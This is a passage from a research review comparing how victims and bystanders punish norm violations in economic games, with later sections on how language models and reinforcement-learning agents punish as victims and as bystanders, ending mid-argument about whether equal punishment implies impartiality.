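In *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) measured how much bystanders hold back from punishing, using a prisoner's dilemma with 254 people in Newcastle, United Kingdom, and 262 in Sonipat, India. Two players who both cooperated earned 72 points each, while one who exploited a cooperator earned 88, or 16 more. Some pairs had one bystander and others had three. Each bystander had 60 points and could spend up to ten on punishing a player, with each point spent taking away 3, the usual ratio. In a third version, the three bystanders could afterwards spend points to punish one another.

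In an experiment in Newcastle, 83% of lone bystanders punished a player who had exploited a cooperator, and they spent an average of 4.09 points. Bystanders punished significantly less often and less heavily when two others were present. A lone bystander took about 12 points from the exploiter, while three together took 22, or a little over a third less each. If bystanders in Fehr and Fischbacher's games reduced their punishment by that much, two would not punish enough to deter violations, but three would. However, people might rely on others less when there is only one other person to rely on.

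The table shows what a player earned on average, after punishment, when the other player cooperated:

| | One bystander | Three bystanders | Three who can punish each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK: cooperate | 70.4 | 68.0 | 64.4 |
| UK: exploit | 76.3 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| India: cooperate | 72.0 | 66.9 | 63.9 |
| India: exploit | 84.2 | 67.7 | 71.5 |

Punishment by three British bystanders removed the profit from exploitation but didn't clearly make it a losing choice, since the difference between 68.0 and 66.0 points was not statistically significant. When the bystanders could punish one another, the exploiter ended up a statistically significant 6.4 points behind. Defecting still earned more than cooperating if the other player also defected, so even these bystanders could protect cooperation only between players who expected it from each other.

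In that last version, when one British bystander had punished an exploiter less than another had, the harsher one paid to punish the milder one in 55% of cases. Fehr and Schmidt's model, in the form Kamei and colleagues use as their main case, does not predict this. In that model, several bystanders share the cost of reducing the exploiter's payoff to their own level, so each should spend less than a lone bystander would, and letting them punish each other should change nothing. But letting them do so brought each bystander's punishment of exploiters back up to a level not significantly different from a lone bystander's. The researchers think people want to do what others in their position do, and that punishing those who hold back strengthens the norm of punishing.

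Indian bystanders punished much less when they were alone. Only seven of 19 (37%) punished the exploiter, and the average punishment was 1.12 points. Both samples of lone bystanders were small, with 23 people in the UK. The presence of others did not make Indian bystanders punish less. Three together took about 20 points from an exploiter, compared with about 4 for one. But groups of three also took more from cooperators, which reduced the reward for cooperating, and exploitation never became a losing choice.

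In the August 2023 version of their paper, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2023) reported that Indian bystanders punished exploiters significantly more when other bystanders were present. In the April 2025 version, the increase was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded only that the number of bystanders had no discernible effect on punishment in India. The later claim is safer. Indian bystanders punished very little when alone, so they couldn't have punished much less in a group. The results therefore don't show that more punitive bystanders in India would resist leaving punishment to others.

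In a questionnaire after the experiment, participants also rated their willingness to punish people who treated them unfairly and people who treated others unfairly. Relative to their willingness to punish for themselves, Indian participants were about 0.16 standard deviations less willing than British participants to punish for others. The gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment may therefore differ between countries, but the experiment could not measure this gap in behaviour because victims had no chance to punish.

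### Confrontation, gossip and avoidance

Deducting points from a dictator is direct punishment, and it is safe because the dictator usually can't retaliate. In daily life, someone who objects to a violation may face an argument or worse. She can punish the offender with less risk by telling other people what he did or by cutting off contact with him.

Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, followed 257 people in the Netherlands for two weeks. Every evening a text message asked them whether someone had done something wrong that affected them personally, and whether they had seen or heard of a wrong done to somebody else. They then reported what they had felt like doing and what they had done. They had gossiped about the offender in 44.1% of cases, confronted him in 35.4% and avoided him in 34.8%. (These add up to more than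 100% because people could do more than one.)

Victims and bystanders reported similar motivations to punish, but victims' odds of confronting the offender were almost three times as high. The gap was smaller for gossip and avoidance, so counting only confrontations would make it look wider than counting all three.

Such a count would also miss much of the punishment. When Molho and colleagues asked again one to two weeks later, participants reported gossip in 45.4% of cases and confrontation in 24.9%, so in at least a fifth of cases people had gossiped about the offender without confronting him. As violations became more serious, people gossiped more and confronted less, perhaps because they were more afraid of the offender, so someone who counted only confrontations might conclude that bystanders cared least about the worst offences.

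Unlike the matched experiments, these diaries don't compare responses to the same violation. People may notice nearly every wrong done to them, but remember a wrong done to someone else only if it was shocking. That could make bystanders look as motivated as victims when they are not. Bystanders may also have heard about an incident afterwards, when it was too late to confront anyone. When participants were physically present, confrontation was almost as common as gossip (42.6% against 45.9%), so opportunity affects how people respond.

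It is also hard to say how severe a punishment gossip is. Molho and colleagues did not measure what the offender lost, and some of the gossip probably did him no harm. But gossip, unlike a deduction point, can create more bystanders. If the stranger in the market tells ten people that the trader gives short change and two of them shop elsewhere, the trader may lose more than he gained by cheating the customer, even though no one confronted him.

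## Does it matter to others who does the punishing?

When other stallholders hear that a customer made a scene over the wrong change, they may put it down to the ten she lost. If a stranger who had lost nothing made the scene, they may instead conclude that people in this market don't tolerate cheating. If so, punishment carries more authority when it comes from someone with nothing to avenge, which is also an old argument against letting people judge their own cases. A bystander's mild punishment might then do more to uphold a norm than a victim's harsh one. To test this, an experimenter has to vary who punishes while keeping the violation and the punishment the same.

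### What observers learn about the norm

Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020), in *The source of punishment matters*, ran two experiments with students in China. In the first, 122 students read about a dictator who had 100 points and gave the recipient 20. They also read a message to the dictator: "You are selfish. You shouldn't think only of yourself." Half believed the recipient had written it, and half believed a bystander had. After about ten minutes of unrelated questions, they estimated how much other students would give in a dictator game and how much others would think a dictator should give. They also decided how much to give another student themselves, with no possibility of punishment.

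In the second experiment, 120 students learned that either most recipients or most bystanders had paid 1 yuan to take 3 from a dictator who kept 8 of 10 yuan. They then answered similar questions and shared ten lottery tickets with another student.

| Average | After a victim's punishment | After a bystander's punishment | Difference in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points others would give | 25.6 | 29.3 | 0.50 |
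| Points others would approve of | 28.0 | 31.9 | 0.47 |
| Points the student gave | 31.5 | 37.1 | 0.42 |
| Tickets others would give | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.42 |
| Tickets others would approve of | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.43 |
| Tickets the student gave | 4.1 | 4.6 | 0.39 |

All six differences were statistically significant and favoured the bystander, but the estimates are imprecise. The true effect on giving could be anywhere from almost nothing to about three quarters of a standard deviation.

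Students who expected others to give more gave more themselves, but their beliefs about what others would approve of made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues estimate that changed expectations about what others would do account for 3.6 of the 5.6 extra points in the first experiment, but only about a quarter of the extra tickets in the second. These estimates may be too high, because generous people may assume that others are generous too.

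Neither experiment included a group that saw no punishment, so the results don't show whether the bystander's punishment made students expect more generosity or the victim's made them expect less, perhaps by reminding them how stingy dictators can be. Only the first would mean that a bystander's punishment strengthens the norm.

### Why a bystander's punishment might be better evidence

Observers could learn more from the same punishment when it comes from a bystander, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks a group is equally likely to condemn or tolerate some act. She expects victims to punish the act 80% of the time if the group condemns it and 50% of the time if the group tolerates it, since many victims will retaliate either way. She expects bystanders to punish it 50% of the time if the group condemns it and 10% of the time if the group tolerates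 it.

If she sees a victim punish, the probability that the group condemns the act rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If she sees a bystander punish, it rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The probability falls further when a victim doesn't punish than when a bystander doesn't, to 29% rather than 36%.

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) developed a full model of this reasoning in *What people learn from punishment*. In their model, observers assume a punisher weighs how punishing would help or hurt her, how much it would harm the offender, and how well the punishment fits the wrong. Observers then use the punishment she chooses to infer how wrong the act probably was and how much she cares about each factor.

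To test the model, they described imaginary societies in which an authority caught someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing". Punishment did more to convince people that daxing was wrong if they believed the authority cared about justice. In a second experiment, people who didn't yet know whether the act was wrong learned more when the offender's ally punished him than when a competitor did. They also learned more when a competitor did nothing than when an ally did nothing, as the calculation above suggests for a forgiving victim.

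None of these authorities was a victim. But a victim, like the competitor, has her own reason to hurt the offender, so the results make Chen and colleagues' finding more plausible. They also suggest limits to the finding. People who already felt sure about the act learned little from seeing it punished, so a bystander's advantage should be greatest for unfamiliar norms. People who thought the act was harmless took punishment as a sign of bias, so having nothing to avenge may not help a bystander much when the audience sees nothing wrong with the act.

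### Do observers think better of bystanders who punish?

Some evidence suggests that it matters to others who does the punishing. Heffner and FeldmanHall found that people would rather deal with a victim who had refrained from punishing than with one who had punished. Among those who had punished, people preferred bystanders to victims. In a further experiment, 189 participants saw lenient victims and punitive bystanders as moral.

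*The Reputation of Punishers Depends on Situations* reports a similar contrast in two online surveys in Japan, with 394 and 400 people. Victims who punished seemed more competitive and less cooperative than victims who did not, regardless of the size of the fine. Bystanders who punished seemed less competitive if they had made an unfair outcome fair. However, the contrast may come from the difference between the games, because the victims were players in a social dilemma and the bystanders were outsiders in a third-party punishment game.

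Mifune, Li and Okuda (2020), in *The Evaluation of Second- and Third-Party Punishers*, first asked 107 students to rate imaginary players on qualities such as trustworthiness and generosity. Students rated bystanders who punished a selfish player in a dictator game above bystanders who did nothing. But they rated victims who punished a free rider in a public goods game below victims who did nothing, much as in the Japanese surveys. A second study used the public goods game for both roles. In it, 127 students rated a punisher who had lost money to the free rider and another who had not taken part in the game. They rated both below people who had not punished, by about the same amount.

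The difference between the games may come from how much money the punishment left the offender. In the dictator scenario, the bystander took 1,000 yen from someone who had kept all 1,000, which left him with nothing, like the recipient. In the public goods scenarios, the punisher took 1,500 yen from the free rider, who ended up 500 yen behind the contributors who had not punished. Students may have disliked a punishment that went beyond making the payoffs equal, whoever imposed it. Mifune and colleagues suggest that students may instead have thought punishment less legitimate in the public goods game because they interpreted the free rider's intentions differently.

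This result weakens the claim that people have more respect for punishers who have no personal stake. It doesn't directly contradict Chen and colleagues, who used the same game for both roles and asked about the norm rather than the punisher. An observer may dislike a bystander who punishes and still learn from her what other people won't tolerate.

### What offenders make of it

If a bystander's punishment has more authority, the offender should find it easier to accept. Twardawski and colleagues preregistered the prediction that offenders would think that victims punish to hurt them or to regain power and self-esteem, and that bystanders punish to do good or to look good.

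In one experimental game, one player could steal up to 15 points from another. There was a 45% chance that the victim would find out and a 45% chance that a bystander would. Whoever found out received 7 extra points, and each point spent on punishment took 3 from the thief. Most players stole, taking 11.3 points on average. Victims spent an average of 2.40 points on punishment and bystanders 2.05, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers then questioned 174 thieves, 96 punished by victims and 78 by bystanders.

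Only the prediction about reputation was supported. Thieves attributed punishment to concern for reputation 0.45 standard deviations more strongly when it came from a bystander than when it came from a victim. They were no more likely to think that a victim wanted to make them suffer than that a bystander did. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

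The severity of the punishment mattered more than who imposed it. When punishment was one standard deviation (2.8 points) more severe, thieves' belief that the punisher had hostile motives was 0.64 standard deviations stronger. The experimenters didn't set the severity, so in principle this could reflect differences between the thieves. But the players were anonymous, so among thieves who had stolen the same amount, severity must have depended largely on which punisher they got. Harsh punishment therefore plausibly caused the suspicion. Thieves who suspected hostile motives also felt worse, were less willing to reconcile with the punisher and gave less to an unrelated person afterwards, though generally resentful people might do all of these things.

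Bystanders were also no better than victims at convincing thieves that they had done wrong. Thieves rated the immorality of their own behaviour at only 2.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, and their ratings did not differ detectably depending on who had punished them.

In an unplanned analysis, Twardawski and colleagues compared thieves who had stolen the same amount and been punished equally severely. Those punished by a bystander felt worse than those punished by the victim (by 0.34 standard deviations) and were less generous to an unrelated person (by 0.40). An extra standard deviation of severity was associated with only 0.16 less generosity, so "severity over source" describes what thieves believed about motives better than how they later behaved. Perhaps thieves resented being punished by someone the theft hadn't affected, but their answers about motives don't show this. The result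 needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

### Whether it helps the victim

Punishment by third parties seems to make victims feel supported rather than unable to defend themselves. In five experiments with 1,231 people in Germany and the United Kingdom, Hechler and Posten (2026, *You Are Not Alone*) found that it made victims feel more powerful, especially when the whole group backed the punishment. According to Hechler and Posten, punishment reassures the victim that the group still shares her values and therefore values her as a member. The punisher didn't need to explain herself for this to work.

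Three experiments described in the *Seedcorn Grant Report by Stefanie Hechler and Ann-Cristin Posten* (2022) suggest that punishment by a whole group empowers victims more than punishment by one member only if the group matters to them. In each, an adviser lied to participants, costing them a bonus. Punishment by all the other group members was no more empowering than punishment by one when those members were anonymous participants. But when participants imagined a team of named colleagues, punishment by the whole team made them feel more powerful than punishment by one colleague or none.

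A colleague who stands up for you isn't neutral, so her authority differs from that of someone with no stake. Her loyalty may be part of the comfort, and a stranger in an anonymous dictator game can offer much less loyalty. The grant report also cites earlier research in which victims regained a sense of power by punishing offenders themselves, so a bystander's punishment isn't the only way to restore that sense and may not be the best.

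Bystanders may also punish more than the victim wants. In *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims’ evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 27 women play recipients who got about 10 tokens while the dictator kept 90. A bystander then left the dictator with all 90, cut him to 50, or cut him to 10. When the dictators were rural students living in hardship, the women thought the cut to 50 was the most appropriate outcome, although it still left them far behind. They also approved less of the cut to 10 than when the dictators were better off. The sample was small, but the result suggests that victims may not always want a bystander to make everything equal.

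### From a changed belief to lasting compliance

The students in Chen and colleagues' study shared money or tickets only once, in the same session in which they read about the punishment. Since nobody could punish them, fear can't explain why some gave more, which gives some support to the idea that they had learned a norm. But the extra 5.6 points were worth about half a yuan, less than ten US cents. People who give away a few more cents just after reading about a selfish dictator may not give up anything substantial a month later, when the example is less fresh and they have seen others get away with selfishness.

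An experiment with 60 graduate students in Shenzhen comes closer to testing whether people keep complying. In *Second-Party and Third-Party Punishment in a Public Goods Experiment* (Zhou, Jiao and Zhang, 2016), the students played 20 rounds of a public goods game, in new groups each round. In one version, players could punish members of their own group. In the other, they could punish only members of a different group, whose contributions didn't affect them. Players contributed an average of 9.8 of their 20 tokens when bystanders did the punishing and 6.4 when victims did.

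Authority may have had little to do with this result, even though it looks like strong support for bystanders. The gap was reversed here, with bystanders spending more on punishment than victims did (1.6 tokens against 0.9). They also punished free riders more heavily and contributors more lightly. Players may have contributed more simply because free riding was more expensive. Zhou and colleagues think the bystanders were angrier because they had met free riders in their own groups and could not punish them. If so, the bystanders also had a wrong to avenge, but it was not committed by the people they punished.

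The bystander version also had only 24 players, who kept meeting one another in new groups. A few generous or harsh players could have influenced everyone else, so the 20 rounds of data are weaker evidence than they may seem. And because players could punish in every round, the experiment can't show whether they would have kept contributing after punishment was no longer possible.

Chen and colleagues suggest that victims' punishment may deter more, because it is usually more frequent and more severe, while bystanders' punishment teaches more. If they are right, the number of people watching matters. Nobody else can learn the norm from a punishment that only the offender knows about, and the thieves in Twardawski and colleagues' game showed no sign of learning more from bystanders than from victims. A bystander's milder punishment could do more good than the victim's in front of a crowd,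 provided that the lesson lasts.

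## How do AI agents punish as victims and as bystanders?

Researchers have started to give these games to AI agents, mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe a game in a written prompt, and the model replies with its move. The same model can easily play both victim and bystander. Each run starts afresh, so the order of the tasks, which affected people's punishment in Fehr and Fischbacher's dictator game, can't distort the comparison between the two roles.

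Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested ten models from five developers, in pairs. One model in each pair answers directly. The other is a "reasoning model", which works through intermediate steps before it answers. (For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, the pair is a single model with its "extended thinking" off and on.) Each model played two punishment games 100 times each. In one it was the victim of a partner who had given it nothing, and in the other it was a bystander to a theft. The last column gives the punishment gap, in runs:

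| Model | Punished as victim | Punished as bystander | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 | −85 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 | −55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 | −7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 | −5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 | −21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92 | 97 | −5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 74 | 100 | −26 |
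| Qwen3-30B | 96 | 100 | −4 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 57 | 59 | −2 |

Newer models have superseded all ten of these. None of the ten punished more often as a victim than as a bystander, although people do in most experiments. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished less often as victims, by gaps too large to be due to chance. The other six gaps are about zero. The average gap is −21, but two thirds of that comes from OpenAI's two models, and without them it is about −9.

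Each of the 100 runs repeats the same prompt, and the answers vary only because a model's word choice is partly random, so the runs are not like a sample of 100 people. GPT-4o's figure of 13 is therefore a fairly precise measure of how it responds to one wording, and another description of the same game might produce a very different number.

### A partner who keeps and a thief who takes

In the victim's game, the model and its partner each start with 100 points. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to give the other 50 points, which are doubled for the recipient. Li and Shirado tell the model that it gave and its partner did not, which leaves the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. Each can then spend 6 points to take 30 away from the other.

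In the bystander's game, the model and two other players each start with 100 points. Player B takes from player C, so C loses 50 points and B gains 30. The model can spend 6 points to reduce B's total by 30, while C can do nothing.

The size and price of the fine are the same in the two games, but very little else is:

| | Victim's game | Bystander's game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the violator did | Kept 50 points instead of giving them | Took points from another player |
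| Violator's gain from doing so | 50 | 30 |
| Victim's loss as a result | 100 | 50 |
| Violator's points before the fine | 200 | 130 |
| Violator's points after the fine | 170 | 100 |
| Punisher's points before paying | 50 | 100 |
| Can the violator fine the punisher? | Yes | No |

The first column of figures differs from the prompt, which gives the model's loss as 50 points and its partner's gain as 100. Both changes came from the model's own gift and would have happened whatever the partner did. When the partner kept his points, he saved the 50 he could have given, and the model missed out on the 100 it would have received.

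The victim's game involves the greater harm, which on its own should lead to more punishment, but the theft in the bystander's game is the clearer violation. The partner had to decide without knowing whether the model would give him anything, and he may have kept his points in case it didn't. The thief took points from someone whose only role in the game was to lose them. An agent that regards giving as optional and stealing as wrong would punish far more often in the bystander's game, even if who the victim was made no difference to its decisions.

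Li and Shirado tested only models, so their study doesn't show how people would respond to these two prompts. If people also fined the thief much more often than the ungenerous partner, the models' gaps would probably reflect the difference between the violations.

The fine also achieves more against the thief, because it takes away exactly what he gained, leaving him with the 100 points he started with. The partner still has 170 points after the fine, more than the 150 he would have had if he had given. An agent that pays for a fine only when it can undo the violation would punish the thief and leave the partner alone.

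A model that punishes in a share *p* of its runs fines the violator an average of 30*p* points, so a partner who keeps the points still gains 50 − 30*p*, and a thief still gains 30 − 30*p*. GPT-4o's average fine is 3.9 points as a victim and 29.4 as a bystander, which leaves the partner 46.1 points ahead and the thief 0.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time in both games, so the gap between its two roles is zero, but its fines take away all of the thief's gain and only 60% of the partner's. Since a fine can't exceed 30 points, no model could have left either violator with a net loss.

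Players who dislike unequal payoffs would punish at least as often when they are the victim as when they are a bystander, so this motive would not produce a reversed gap here. The fine moves the victim from 150 points behind her partner to 126 behind, and it moves the bystander from 30 points behind the thief to 6 behind. Each spends 6 points to narrow the difference by 24. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the victim therefore punishes if α, her dislike of being behind, is above one quarter. The same is true of a bystander who compares herself only with the thief. If she also compares herself with the thief's victim, she punishes only if α is above a threshold that lies between 0.4 and 0.5.

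Victims might punish less than bystanders out of prudence. The six points spent on a fine are 12% of what the victim has left but only 6% of what the bystander has. The victim's partner is also deciding whether to fine her, so she could end up with just 14 points. Li and Shirado also left it uncertain in both games whether the players would meet again, so that the models wouldn't treat the round as the last one. A punisher might therefore hope to deter the violator or fear his revenge, unlike in the anonymous one-shot games that people usually play.

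These differences cover most of what a fair comparison has to match. GPT-4o responded very differently to the two prompts, but Li and Shirado's results can't show that its role was the reason.

### Always Option A

In Li and Shirado's games, the models could choose only whether to punish, not how harshly. In Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma, the gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment was almost entirely in the amount people spent, so a model that behaved like those people would show a gap of about zero in Li and Shirado's games. The high punishment rates also make a gap harder to detect, because a model that punishes in 96 to 100 runs out of 100 can hardly punish more often in one role than in the other.

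Another problem is that punishing was always "Option A", the first choice on the list. Cooperating was also Option A in the two other two-option games, a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked Option A in 396 of its 400 runs across these four games, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking picked it in 388. These models may be very cooperative and strict about norms, or they may favour the first option. Li and Shirado recommend shuffling the order in future experiments.

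A version of each game with no violation would have helped to settle this, and experiments with people usually include one. Li and Shirado never showed the models a partner who had given or a player B who had left C alone, so a model that fined its partner 100 times out of 100 might have fined a generous partner just as often.

GPT-4o's result is harder to explain by a preference for the first option. It picked Option A in 95, 96 and 98 runs of the other three games but in only 13 runs as a victim, so something in the victim's prompt changed its choice. A preference for the first option doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's results either, because the model mostly picked Option B in the cooperation games and Option A in the punishment games.

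### What reasoning does to punishment

Li and Shirado mainly wanted to know whether reasoning makes models more selfish. They borrow the phrase "calculated greed" from research on people, some of which suggests that people cooperate on impulse and become more selfish when they stop to think. Their best evidence is about cooperation. GPT-4o contributed to a public good in 96% of runs, but in only 33% when they made it write out its reasoning in 15 steps first. For punishment, they only compared the two models in each pair and did not run this test.

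As a victim, the reasoning model in each of the five pairs punished less often than the other model. As bystanders, the reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Qwen also punished less often than the models they were paired with, as greed predicts, since punishers give up points. But DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished the thief in every run as bystanders, slightly more often than the models they were paired with. DeepSeek-R1's behavior is especially odd for a greedy model, because it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game but always gave up points to punish a theft from somebody else.

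For DeepSeek and Claude, reasoning reduced punishment only in the victim's game, so victims went from punishing about as much as bystanders to punishing less. One guess is that a model that reasons calculates that the fine exactly cancels the thief's gain but can't cancel the partner's. Greed may still explain part of the drop among victims. The comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning for Claude and Qwen, because the other pairs are separate models that may differ in other ways too.

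### Is punishing a general trait?

Li and Shirado adapted their games from a 2014 study of human players by Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand. In that study, people who punished as victims also tended to punish as bystanders, but their punishment was hardly related to how much they cooperated. In people, then, readiness to punish seems to be a separate trait from generosity.

Across the ten models, the correlation between rates of punishment as victims and as bystanders is 0.56. Bystander punishment is about as closely correlated with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (0.60), but victim punishment is much less so (0.18). This would suggest that models that punish the thief more are also more willing in general to do what is socially approved. However, there are only ten models, in five related pairs, and none of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from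 zero.

The ultimatum game is a second measure of how models punish as victims, and it doesn't agree well with the first. Li and Shirado asked each model for the smallest share of 100 points it would accept. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 10 points, although GPT-4o had punished its ungenerous partner in 13 runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 90. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had punished every time, would accept as little as about 9.

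Price doesn't explain this. Rejecting an offer of 10 points costs the model 10 and the proposer 90, so it takes away 9 points for each point spent, while the fine takes away only 5. Judged on price alone, a model that always pays for the fine should also reject the offer. However, the model starts the ultimatum game with nothing, so rejecting an offer leaves it with nothing. A model that readily punishes as a victim in one game may tolerate nearly anything in another, so a single game is a poor basis for calling it forgiving or vengeful.

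### Outraged bystanders

Other experiments have put language models in only one of the two roles, so they don't allow a matched comparison, but they help explain why models punish so readily as bystanders.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared 1,017 people with four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. One player divided 30 points with another, either equally or keeping up to 20. A bystander had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to wipe out everything the first player had earned. Each participant saw all sixty combinations of six divisions and ten amounts to give up. Liu and colleagues ran each model 1,017 times, each time with the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant.

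The models punished much more often than people did, and in a different pattern. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the division moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about the same up to 20–10. A selfish player who faces bystanders like these has a good reason not to take the first extra point, but if he does take it, he does better to keep 20 than 16, because he is about equally likely to lose everything either way.

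The equal division serves as a control, which Li and Shirado's games lack. Punishment jumped when the division became unequal, so these models were not simply fining everybody.

The cost of punishing affected the models' decisions less than people's. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each punishment decision, then calculated how much each piece of information contributed to the predictions. Cost accounted for about 31% of the total contribution for people and between 11% and 28% for the models. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to cost more like people did, while GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing cost more.

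It is doubtful that any of these models lost anything by punishing, because a model can't do anything with its points. The human participants earned only a hundredth of a yuan for each point, but they could spend it. A model that ignores how many points it gives up may just be treating them as the numbers in a story, so its punishing doesn't show that it cares more about fairness than about its own payoff. The same doubt applies to the 6 points in Li and Shirado's games.

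Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rate how good or bad they felt after seeing each division, on a scale from −100 to 100. After unfair divisions, the models' ratings were 19 to 48 points lower than people's. In three of the four models, the ratings also correlated more strongly with punishment than people's did (−0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.19 for people).

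To test whether the feelings affected the decisions, Liu and colleagues repeated the game without asking for ratings. Both people and models punished less. The drop was larger in GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to make moral decisions.

A simpler explanation for the models is that a language model's next words depend on what it has already written. If it has just rated an unfair division at −80, punishing the person responsible is the consistent way to continue. Being asked about feelings also suggests to the model that they are relevant. Neither explanation requires the model to have had any emotion before Liu and colleagues asked about it. In people, though, Liu and colleagues showed that rating feelings leads to more punishment than doing a sum on the same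 kind of grid, so the effect isn't just due to answering an extra question.

The models' outrage may be so strong because of the text they learned from, much of which is probably about how people ought to feel about injustice or imagine they would feel. People whom Pedersen and colleagues asked to imagine watching a theft predicted nearly three times as much anger as real bystanders felt. A model in the bystander's role may therefore behave more like somebody describing a good bystander than like a real one. This would help to explain why GPT-4o punished 98 times out of 100, but it is speculation, and nobody has reported comparable ratings from these models as victims.

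Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, gave almost the same game to five models, including GPT-4o. Two of the researchers worked on both projects. The team emphasises that the models responded to the price of punishing as well as to the degree of unfairness. The two findings are compatible because a model can respond to price, but less than a person would.

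### Punishment without retaliation

The human gap may come largely from victims' desire to hit back, so it matters whether models hit back at all. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play ten rounds of a public goods game, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models. After each round, every agent could punish any of the others, spending 1 token to take away 3, which is the usual rate. There were no bystanders, as is usual in this game.

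In experiments with people, the chance to punish raises contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among Teo's agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. One reason is that in three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. Teo warns that this pattern was unstable, but it is a good reason to check whom a model punishes before treating its punishment as norm enforcement.

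Teo then looked for retaliation by correlating how much punishment an agent received in one round with how much it dealt out in the next. The correlations were close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.12, which Teo takes as a sign that the agents don't retaliate.

The prompts may explain these near-zero correlations more simply. In the examples Teo prints, the prompt for deciding whom to punish gives only each member's contribution in the current round. It doesn't include whether anyone punished the agent in the previous round, and the agent is never told who did. An agent can't retaliate without that information, so the correlations would be near zero even for a model that would retaliate if it had it.

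The experiment also tests only one kind of injury, being punished. An agent that ignores being punished might still react strongly to being cheated. Testing that would require varying how much the agent loses from the others' low contributions while keeping those contributions the same.

### Agents that learn to punish

Language models are trained on human writing about fairness and revenge before they play these games. An older line of research trains agents from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, trained populations of five such agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In some populations, agents could punish their own partners, which they call direct punishment. In others, only agents from outside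 the pair could punish, and in a third group both partners and outsiders could.

The agents punished only when doing so brought them a net gain in reward. An agent lost 10 units of reward each time it punished. In one version, it got 7 units back for punishing a defector, a net loss of 3, and no population learned to punish or to cooperate. This was still true when punishing defectors improved an agent's reputation and other agents could choose partners by reputation. In another version, the punisher got 12 units back, a net gain of 2, and cooperation emerged in every type of population. That version works more like a bounty than like costly punishment, so it can't show whether agents would give anything up to enforce a norm, either as victims or as bystanders.

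With the bounty, populations with direct punishment went through a long early period in which agents often punished cooperators. After about 140 of the 2,000 episodes, they began to learn to punish only defectors, and once most agents cooperated, they punished very little. Populations with third-party punishment learned to cooperate sooner and ended up cooperating slightly more, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, so they earned less in total than populations with direct punishment. Populations with both kinds of punishment learned to cooperate fastest and cooperated the most. They earned the least because each game gave agents twice as many chances to punish.

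In the populations with both kinds of punishment, Dasgupta and Musolesi found the same level from partners as from outsiders. This apparent punishment gap of zero came from agents that had no way to treat their own partner differently from a stranger's. Each agent used a single neural network for both decisions, and the network's only input was what the two players had done in the game the agent was judging. Nothing in that input marked whether the agent was one of those players.

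## Would an agent that punishes equally in both roles be an impartial enforcer?

An agent that punishes equally in both roles is not necessarily an impartial enforcer. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents did so only because they could not tell which role they were in. They would have punished equally in both roles even if they had punished every cooperator and spared every defector.

An enforcer is impartial if its sanctions depend on the act and its circumstances, and not on whether the enforcer was the victim. The circumstances include how much harm the act did, whether the violator meant it, what a sanction costs and how good the evidence is. If an agent fines someone 30 points for stealing 20 from it, it should also fine him 30 for stealing 20 from a stranger, provided it is equally sure of the facts and the fine costs it the same. The punishment gap measures only the effect of the agent's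 role, not whether its sanctions also depend on the act, as impartiality requires.

### From a missing gap to impartiality

An argument from a missing gap to impartiality might go like this:

1. The agent punishes a violation equally as victim and as bystander.
2. Therefore its role does not affect how it punishes.
3. It punishes the act because the act breaks a norm.
4. An agent that punishes acts because they break a norm, whatever its own role, is an impartial enforcer.

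An experiment can establish 1, and 4 is close to the definition. The trouble is with 2 and 3.

An agent could punish equally in both roles without being impartial if two effects of its role cancel out. In Li and Shirado's games, the victim's partner could fine the victim in return, while the bystander was safe from retaliation. Suppose that wanting to get even adds 4 points to what an agent spends on punishment as a victim, and wanting to avoid provoking its partner subtracts 4. The agent would spend the same in both roles, but if the violator couldn't retaliate, it would spend 4 points more as a victim than as a bystander.

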